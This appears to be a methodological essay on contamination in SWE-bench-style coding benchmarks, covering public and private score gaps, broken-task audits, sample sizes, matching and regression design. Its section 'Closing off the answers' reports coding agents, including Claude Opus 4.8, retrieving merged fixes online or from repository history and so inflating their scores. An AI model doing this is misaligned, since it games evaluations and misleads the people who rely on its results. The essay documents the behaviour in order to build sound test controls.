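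With roughly 250 tasks per quarter, an effect of several points could go unnoticed. Still, the result suggests that ordinary exposure to a fix does not help much. If memory explains a large part of the 20-point drop from Verified, models must remember Verified's fixes better than those of other old issues. They might, because people have copied the benchmark's data widely and most of its fixes have been public for longer.

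Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, also compare two periods. Their benchmark selects issues by creation date and flags any result where a task is older than the model's release. The first version had 294 tasks from 169 repositories, all from 2025. They excluded fixes that changed more than three files, tasks that a language model rated as hard, and tasks whose tests failed because of a missing name. They ran each model five times in the same simple agent program. These are some of the average resolve rates:

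| Model | Released | January 2025 issues | March–April 2025 issues | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 31.1% | 26.7% | – |
| DeepSeek V3 (new version) | March 2025 | 21.7% | 21.3% | 39.7% |
| DeepSeek V3 (first version) | December 2024 | 19.1% | 21.9% | 35.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | 8.2% | 11.2% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 8.2% | 9.3% | 11.3% |

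The models from 2024 can't have trained on either batch, so their scores show whether the later one was harder. It apparently wasn't, because all four tested did slightly better on it, by 1.9 points on average. GPT-4.1 did 4.4 points worse, a drop of about 6 points relative to the 2024 models.

We would expect this pattern if GPT-4.1 had trained on the January fixes. But training usually ends some months before release, so even the January issues may have been new to it. Each batch also has only a little over 100 tasks, so the margin of error for one model's score is around 10 points. None of the other models released after February 2025 showed a clear drop.

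Scores drop much more from Verified to the March–April issues, by up to 18.4 points for the newer DeepSeek model. But the newer issues also come from different repositories, as in the file-finding tests that borrowed SWE-rebench issues, so we can't tell how much of the drop is due to remembered fixes and how much to familiarity with the repositories. Badertdinov and colleagues add that their automatic process lets through some tasks that can't be solved from the issue alone, which would lower every model's score.

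Comparing the two DeepSeek versions avoids much of this, because both were tested on the same tasks. The newer version scored 4.5 points higher on Verified but about 1 point higher overall on the new issues (2.6 points higher on January's and 0.6 points lower on March–April's). Some of its gain on Verified may therefore come from memory or from tuning that suits the benchmark. With so few new tasks, though, we can't rule out that it improved equally on Verified and the new issues.

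In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) found a clearer drop at the cutoff for questions about code. They matched 1,318 questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, to 134 open-source Java projects. They tested two models on 482 of the questions without showing them the code, and language models graded the answers from 1 to 10 against the accepted ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 6.59 on questions from before its cutoff and 5.44 on later ones. GPT-4o's average fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Both drops were statistically significant.

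Alebachew and colleagues attribute much of the models' success on earlier questions to memorised answers, and some answers repeated the accepted ones almost word for word. They also gave Claude tools to search the code. Its scores rose to 7.00 on earlier questions and 5.68 on later ones, and the gap grew slightly, from 1.15 to 1.32. The tools should have narrowed the gap if Claude had done worse on later questions only because it knew less about recent versions of the projects.

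This looks more like an instance effect than a repository effect, but the later questions may be harder. Programmers can now ask a chatbot their easy questions, which would leave the difficult ones for Stack Overflow. Testing an older model on the same questions would help show whether they had become harder. Answering a question also differs from fixing a bug, because there is no test suite to rule out an answer that only sounds right.

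### Public and private code in SWE-Bench Pro

The tasks so far all come from public repositories. To test models on private code as well, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, bought codebases from startups. Their employer, Scale AI, runs the benchmark, which has three sets:

| Set | Tasks | Source | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | 11 public repositories | Tasks and results |
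| Held-out | 858 | 12 other public repositories | Neither |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private codebases from startups | Results only |

The name "held-out" is confusing because Scale AI holds back the tasks, but the code is public. A model may have trained on those 12 repositories, so they don't qualify as held-out repositories in Set E's sense. Only the commercial set comes close to Set E. The held-out set is meant for checking later whether developers have overfitted to the public tasks.

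These are the scores of the same models on the public and commercial sets:

| Model | Public | Commercial | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | 23.3% | 14.9% | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

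Every model does worse on the private commercial code than on the public set, by 6 points on average. GPT-5 scores higher than Opus 4.1 on the public set but lower on the commercial set, although with 276 commercial tasks this reversal could be due to chance.

Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* reports that Opus 4.1 scored 22.7% on the public set and 17.8% on the commercial set. The public scores in this table come from runs limited to 50 turns and $2 per task. The paper also reports higher public scores from runs without the $2 limit, in which Sonnet 4 reached 42.7%. Comparing that figure with Sonnet 4's commercial score would give a gap of 34 points instead of 8.5.

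Even the smaller gaps may come from differences in difficulty rather than unfamiliarity. On the public set, models generally did better in Go and Python than in JavaScript and TypeScript, and some models resolved more than half of the tasks in one repository while no model reached 10% in another. With only 11 repositories in one set and 18 in the other, a few difficult codebases could account for much of the gap.

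Deng and colleagues analyse only the public set by language and size of fix, to avoid leaking information about the private code, so outsiders can't match the two sets on these features. The sets may also differ in code quality. The public projects are established and well documented, while a startup may have written its code in a hurry and documented little of it. That would make the code harder to work on even for a model that had trained on it.

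### What a restrictive licence can prevent

All the public repositories in SWE-Bench Pro have copyleft licences such as the GPL. These let anyone use and change the code, but require those who distribute a modified version to release its source code under the same terms. Deng and colleagues expect AI companies to leave such code out of their training data to avoid legal trouble.

Scale Labs fairly calls this a "legal deterrent". Anyone can still download the code, and a company may decide that the licence doesn't restrict training. A company that does filter by licence can still miss copies of the code in other projects, a problem that also affects repositories that look new.

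A GPL licence does not reliably keep a repository out of training data. Pylint, one of the 12 SWE-bench repositories, has a GPL licence according to the list that Zhang and colleagues published, yet BenchChecker found signs of all 12 in every closed model it analysed. OpenAI also found some contamination in SWE-Bench Pro when it questioned models, though less than in Verified. Scale AI has published the 731 public tasks with their solutions, so newer models could learn the fixes from the benchmark's own files.

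Private code gives much stronger protection, but to test a closed model on it, Scale AI normally has to send parts of the code to the model's developer and trust the developer not to train on them.

### From 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months

In its summer 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI notes that the best score on the public set rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Wombatech, a site that tracks these scores, had listed the 80.3% by June, and Hanks mentions the audit's result in *SWE-bench Pro*, a guide last checked on 10 August.

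Models improved a lot in that time, but the test conditions improved too. The 23.3% came from Scale AI's early runs with tight limits, while Wombatech attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5 in Anthropic's own set-up. Removing the cost limit alone seems to have raised Sonnet 4's score by 25 points. Scale AI later dropped that limit in its standard runs and allowed 250 turns. Some agents may also have looked up answers. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a new model, describes changing the official test environment so that agents couldn't find the fix in the repository's history.

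The audit looked for faulty tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks, which OpenAI then checked in two ways. AI agents with access to the code investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks (27.4% of the 731) to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 (34.1%) to be broken. The estimate of about 30% that led OpenAI to withdraw its recommendation comes from these two counts.

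Some of the faults can lower a score by making a task too hard, while others can raise it by letting the tests accept an incomplete fix.

The broken tasks also make the highest scores suspicious. A model that scores 80.3% passes 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 are sound, so it must pass at least 105 broken ones. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main fault in about 69 tasks, which leaves at least 36 passes on tasks with some other fault. By the agents' count, the minimum is 26. As with Verified's faulty tasks, these passes could reflect memory, good guesses or faults that were milder than the reviewers thought.

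### Why the gap between Verified and Pro does not measure memory

When SWE-Bench Pro came out, Scale AI reported that most top models scored over 70% on Verified, but the best scored about 23% on Pro. The difference may not show how much memorisation had inflated Verified scores.

Most of the other differences between the benchmarks also lower scores on Pro. Its average reference solution changes 107 lines across 4.1 files, whereas 161 of Verified's 500 tasks need only one or two changed lines. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* points out that Verified covers only Python, while Pro's public set spans four languages. The repositories are also different, many of Pro's tasks are faulty, and the early runs had tight limits.

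The gap between Verified and Pro scores has also shrunk too quickly to be a measure of memorisation. It was at least 47 points for the top models in 2025, but only about 15 for Claude Fable 5, which scored 95.0% on Verified and 80.3% on Pro. Memorisation of Verified's fixes surely didn't fall by that much. Better programming ability, larger budgets and exposure to Pro's tasks could all have narrowed the gap, and Verified scores had little room left to rise.

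### Current scores on public and private code

Comparing SWE-bench Pro's public and commercial sets at least keeps the style of task the same. Morph, a company that tracks the leaderboards, reported in October 2026 that the model Muse Spark 1.1 led both of Scale AI's standard rankings, with 61.5% on the public set and 51.5% on the commercial set.

This 10-point gap is about the same as GPT-5's a year earlier, although the scores are now more than twice as high. The margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the gap is unlikely to be chance alone. It could come from harder code, familiarity with the public repositories, remembered fixes, or a mixture. Morph also lists a public score of 89.9% for Claude Opus 5.5, but that comes from developers' own figures and has no matching commercial score. Several other leading models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, had no entry in either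 standard ranking.

The repaired public set, SWE-Bench Pro V2, came out on 22 September with 642 tasks. Its scores on public code should be more reliable, but they should not be compared with the existing commercial scores. If the commercial tasks contain as many faults as the original public ones did, a model could score lower on them than on V2 only because more of them are broken.

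## Sampling, matching and sample size for a full test

None of the studies described so far ran one model on all five sets of issues while keeping the tasks similar. A team planning such a test should make most of its decisions before seeing any scores, because almost every choice about which issues to include could move the result by a few points.

### Fixing the model and the dates

The team first chooses an exact model version and an agent program to run it in, and uses both for all five sets, because the program can also affect the score. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified. In the 35 runs that allowed a proper comparison, it attributed 81% of the variation in ability to the model, 14% to the agent program and 5% to the particular pairing. A program tuned on SWE-bench could raise the score on published issues more than on others, so a minimal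 one is safer.

The release date of the exact model version is a safer dividing line than the stated training cutoff, which can be incomplete. An issue written after the release date can't have been in the training data, but the team loses some months of fresh issues by using this later date.

### Why repositories limit the conclusions

SWE-bench Verified has 500 issues, but Django supplies 231 of them, SymPy 75 and Sphinx 44. A simple formula shows how uneven this is:

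> effective number of repositories = 1 ÷ sum of the squared shares

If twelve repositories had equal shares of the issues, the effective number of repositories would be 12. The shares of Verified's three largest repositories alone give 1 ÷ (0.462² + 0.150² + 0.088²), or 4.1. Adding matplotlib (34 issues), scikit-learn (32), astropy and xarray (22 each), pytest (19), pylint (10), Requests (8), seaborn (2) and Flask (1) lowers the number to 3.9.

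If models find some repositories harder than others, SWE-bench Verified averages out those differences only about as well as four equally large projects would. Adding more Django issues would improve the estimate for Django but not for other projects. This matters a great deal for claims about familiar and unfamiliar code in general, though not for someone who cares only about these 12 repositories.

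### How many issues and repositories

Suppose the team wants to tell a resolve rate of 80% from one of 70%. It accepts a 5% risk of finding a gap that doesn't exist and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a gap that does. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for this. With different issues in each group, it becomes:

> issues per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.3) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 290

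The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle bracket adds the variances of the two groups, and 0.1 is the gap.

This assumes that the issues are independent, but issues from the same repository tend to be hard or easy together. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between repositories. It raises the requirement by a factor called the design effect:

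> design effect = 1 + (issues per repository − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 25 issues per repository and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 2.2. The team then needs about 640 issues from 26 repositories in each group. Other ways of spreading the issues give different totals:

| Issues per repository | Issues per group | Repositories per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 350 | 70 |
| 10 | 430 | 43 |
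| 25 | 640 | 26 |
| 100 | 1,730 | 18 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 15 |

If each group has fewer than 15 repositories, adding more issues cannot make the test sensitive enough. The benchmark has only 12 repositories, so the team has to compensate by using more repositories from outside it. With 25 fresh issues from each of the 12 benchmark repositories and each of 26 outside ones, the test could reliably detect a gap of about 12 points, but not one of 10.

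The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. Bulut found that the repository explained 7% of the variation in difficulty among Verified's issues. That figure is at best a rough guide, because it is on a different scale and comes from 12 popular Python projects. A more varied sample could easily have a higher correlation. At 0.10, the team would need 40 repositories per group instead of 26, so it should estimate the correlation in a pilot study before collecting the full sample.

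Small effects need far more data. The first imaginary model resolved 80%, 68%, 72%, 66% and 58% of the issues in Sets A to E. To detect its gaps with the same power, the team would need these numbers of issues, even if every issue were independent:

| Comparison | Gap in points | Issues needed in each set |
|---|---|---|
| Published benchmark issues (A) and fresh issues from the same repositories (B) | 12 | 210 |
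| Fresh issues from other familiar repositories (D) and from held-out ones (E) | 8 | 570 |
| The drop from A to B, minus the drop from older to fresh issues in other repositories (C to D) | 6 | 1,750 |
| Fresh issues from benchmark repositories (B) and from other familiar ones (D) | 2 | 8,700 |

No realistic test could detect the 2-point gap. Detecting the 6-point gap would require most of the original SWE-bench, because SWE-bench Verified is too small.

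Clustering by repository adds less uncertainty to the comparison between published and fresh benchmark issues (Sets A and B), because the same repositories supply both. If each repository also supplies the same share of both sets, its general difficulty cancels out. The remaining uncertainty comes from variation among issues and from differences between repositories in how far scores drop from Set A to Set B.

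### Finding fresh issues and held-out repositories

Fresh issues from the benchmark's own repositories (Set B) are the hardest to find in sufficient numbers. Zhang and colleagues collected 216 spanning 16 months. At that rate, 300 would take almost two years, and few people would still be interested in the model by then. Matplotlib supplied 85 of the 216, pylint 57, Sphinx 39 and xarray 29, while SymPy and Flask supplied two each and pytest and Requests one each, so the effective number of repositories is 3.6. The team could add Django issues from the project's separate ticket system, or pay engineers to write new tasks.

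Many other public repositories are available. *SWEE-Bench*, the collection in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks* (2025), includes more than 130, many of which supply only two or three tasks. The most efficient way to fill Sets C and D (older and fresh issues from other familiar repositories) is to take a few issues from each of many projects. The team should group the projects by language and size, then choose among them at random to avoid favouring those that happen to suit the model.

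The team needs evidence that the code in held-out repositories (Set E) was absent from training, though an outsider can't prove this. BenchChecker's repository test can find signs of exposure, but a model may have trained on a small project without memorising enough of it for the test to detect. The history of the code is better evidence. The owner should confirm that it was never public, that nobody copied it from a public project, and that no engineer has sent it to an AI company that might train on it.

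Mistakenly treating familiar repositories as held-out will make familiarity look less important than it is. If a quarter of the supposedly held-out issues come from repositories that the model has seen, a true 8-point gap between Sets D and E will appear as about 6 points. Finding enough private codebases is also a problem. Scale AI's commercial set has 276 tasks from 18 private codebases, or about 15 each. At 15 tasks per codebase, detecting a 10-point gap would require 33 private codebases and 33 public ones for comparison.

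### Matching the issues

The sets should differ in what the model has seen but be equally difficult. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, used 45,769 tasks to test which features predict difficulty. Features of the gold patch, the repository and the issue text predicted success fairly well (AUC 0.863). The best predictors were how scattered the changes were and how large the repository was. The wording of the issue mattered mainly for tasks of medium difficulty. They used only one model, and most of the tasks were artificial bugs, so the ranking of predictors may differ for real issues.

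The team should therefore match on the number of files changed, separate edits and lines changed, and on the size of the repository. Line counts are a useful guide to effort. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that fixes rated at under 15 minutes change 5 lines on average, those rated at 15 minutes to an hour change 14, and those rated at 1–4 hours change 50. Programming language has to match too, as does the type of request, since 87% of Verified's tasks are bug fixes.

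Human reviewers need to read each issue text. They can rate its clarity and note its length and whether it names a file or suggests a fix, ideally without knowing which set the issue belongs to. They should also check the tests and screen every set as strictly as reviewers screened SWE-bench Verified.

Matching issues by how many existing models solve them would remove the effect that the team wants to measure, because those models may have memorised the published fixes. A hard issue whose fix every model has memorised would look easy, and the team would pair it with a fresh issue that really is easy.

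### Separating memory from the passage of time

Even well-matched issues differ in date. The same problem misled researchers working on membership inference, which means telling whether a particular text was in a model's training data. Some test collections used older articles as examples of training data and articles from after the model's cutoff as examples of text it was not trained on. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that detection methods did significantly better on such collections than when both groups came from the same period.

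*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) compares two sets of Wikipedia articles that were not in the tested models' training data, one older and one written after 2023. A detection method still separated the two sets, so it must have been responding to the date. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that one can often sort such texts without using the model, by working out when they were written.

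A drop from old Django issues to new ones could be misleading in the same way. Collecting a newer batch doesn't help by itself, as *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) points out about an updated Wikipedia collection whose makers had changed only the date separating old text from new.

The most careful attempt to build a comparable set after the fact comes from Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*. They wrote new questions to imitate part of TruthfulQA, a public test of common misconceptions, and called the result a retro-holdout. They accepted it only after four checks found no difference from the public questions:

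- Models from before TruthfulQA's release scored about the same on both.
- A trained classifier couldn't tell the two apart.
- A numerical comparison of the questions' meanings found no unusual difference.
- People who saw two public questions and one new one picked out the new one 31% of the time, about what guessing would give.

Some of the 20 models then tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions than on the new ones. The difficulty check had found no difference between the two sets, but its margin of error was 7 or 8 points for two of the three older models, so the new questions could have been noticeably harder.

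Fresh SWE-bench issues would probably fail the classifier check, because they mention newer software versions. This is harmless if the version number doesn't make the bug harder, so the check on difficulty is the most useful one to borrow. The team runs an older model on the same issues, choosing one whose training ended before any of the fixes became public. Suppose it resolves 30% of the published issues and 26% of the fresh ones. Memory can't explain those 4 points. If the current model drops by 12 points on the same issues, about 8 remain for memory to explain. (Comparing odds instead of percentages, which is fairer when one model is much stronger, gives 7.8.)

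The team would have to restrict this check to the most recent published issues. About half of Verified's issues date from 2020 or earlier, according to Brand and Denain, and no model from that time could resolve enough of them to be informative. Companies also withdraw old models, so a model with downloadable weights is a safer choice.

Weak models can also hide a difference in difficulty. Haimes and colleagues compare this to giving a primary school pupil two maths tests, one of which includes university questions. The pupil may fail everything advanced and so score the same on both. The researchers helped their older models by giving them worked examples and counting a question as correct if any of several answers was right. In a coding test, the team could count an issue as resolved if any of ten attempts passes, or tell the model which files to change.

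The code changes too. An older model may do worse on fresh issues partly because it doesn't know the latest version of Django, so subtracting its whole drop could remove too much. To avoid this, engineers could write new tasks for the old version of the code. These tasks should require behaviour that the project has never had. If the engineers made tasks by breaking existing code instead, the fix would be the original code, which the model has probably trained on.

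### Closing off the answers

An agent with internet access may find the fix instead of working it out. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* describes how Cursor, a coding tool company, used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro. The model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved the fix. Opus 4.8 found the merged pull request or corrected file online in 57% of all attempts, and searched the repository's stored history for the fix in 9%.

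When Cursor removed the history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point. Losing legitimate help, such as online manuals, may explain some of the drop, but the difference between models is large enough to matter.

Open access would distort the five-set comparison because an agent can look up the fix for any public issue, old or fresh, but not for private code. If lookup added 14 points to scores on fresh issues from familiar public repositories (Set D) and nothing to scores on held-out ones (Set E), the team could mistake the resulting 14-point gap for repository-level bias.

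The team should therefore replace each repository's history with a single commit, install the required software in advance and block the network. Cursor still allowed package downloads, which could let an agent fetch a later release of the project it is fixing. A complete block like Epoch AI's prevents this. The team should also check the installed programs. In one of Cursor's tests, an agent tried to reproduce a bug in jq, a data-processing tool, using the copy on the test machine. That copy already contained the fix, so the agent inferred that a solution existed and searched for it.

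The same restrictions must apply to private code, or the sets will differ in more than exposure. Some tasks won't run offline. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of Verified's 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on its system. The team should decide which tasks to exclude by testing the gold patch before it runs the model.

### Several attempts, but not instead of more issues

A model can score differently on the same issues from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts on Verified and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their analysis implies that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Shen and colleagues found somewhat less variation, with a median standard deviation of 1.2 points across 78 experimental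 conditions.

Repeating the runs doesn't make up for having too few issues. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) reports an intraclass correlation of at least 0.71 between attempts at the same issue, so they mostly succeed or fail together. At 0.71, five attempts at each of 290 issues are about as informative as one attempt at each of 380, but require almost four times as many runs. Three attempts per issue are probably enough, and the rest of the budget is better spent on more repositories.

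Lowering the temperature to get steadier answers is not a good alternative. Miller points out that this changes the model's behaviour and can turn random variation within issues into larger differences between them, which extra attempts can't average out.

### The regression

The team can analyse all the attempts together with a logistic regression, which models the odds of success. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a resolve rate of 80% means odds of 4.

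> log-odds of resolving an issue = b₀ + b₁ × issue exposure + b₂ × repository exposure + b₃ × issue exposure × repository exposure + matching features + repository effect + issue effect

Each exposure variable is 1 if the model trained on that material and 0 otherwise. The invented training experiment with four versions of a model shows what the coefficients mean. Its resolve rates were 40% with neither kind of exposure, 50% with only the fixes, 46% with only the rest of the repository and 64% with both.

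| Coefficient | Meaning | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Success on an unseen issue in an unseen repository | Odds of 0.67 |
| b₁ | Gain from having seen the fix, in an otherwise unseen repository | Odds × 1.50 |
| b₂ | Gain from having seen the repository, on an unseen issue | Odds × 1.28 |
| b₃ | Extra gain from a seen fix when the repository is familiar too | Odds × 1.39 |

The last two terms in the formula are random effects. The repository effect accounts for differences in difficulty between repositories that remain after matching. The issue effect does the same for issues, and keeps three attempts at one issue from counting as three independent observations.

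Sets A to E aren't enough to estimate every coefficient, because none of them contains a seen issue from an unseen repository. They give only the sum of b₁ and b₃, which is the gain from a seen fix in a familiar repository. Estimating b₁ and b₃ separately requires a training experiment.

With the five sets, the team can instead add a term for the benchmark's repositories and let the gain from seen issues differ there. For the first imaginary model, having seen an issue multiplies the odds by 1.32 in other familiar repositories and by 1.88 in the benchmark's. The ratio of the two, 1.42, corresponds to the 6-point difference in differences. As before, these gains include any change in difficulty over time that the matching missed.

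The gain from remembered fixes may also vary between repositories. If it is 15 points on Django and 2 on Sphinx, a regression that assumes one common gain will make the result look too certain. The team should let the gain vary, although 12 benchmark repositories are few for estimating how much it varies. In Bulut's simulations, which had only six agent programs, 95% intervals contained the true value 82% to 92% of the time.

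A simple safeguard is to repeat the calculation many times on random draws of whole repositories, as *Continue or Restart?* did for its own comparison. *evalci* (2026) describes a free software library for this kind of analysis. The team should also leave out each repository in turn to check whether the effect depends on a single one, such as Django.

To claim that memory or familiarity adds nothing, a team needs more than a gap that isn't statistically significant. It has to state in advance the largest gap it would consider negligible, such as 3 points, and then show that the whole margin of error lies within that limit. Based on the sample sizes above, this would take thousands of issues, so most teams can only rule out large effects.
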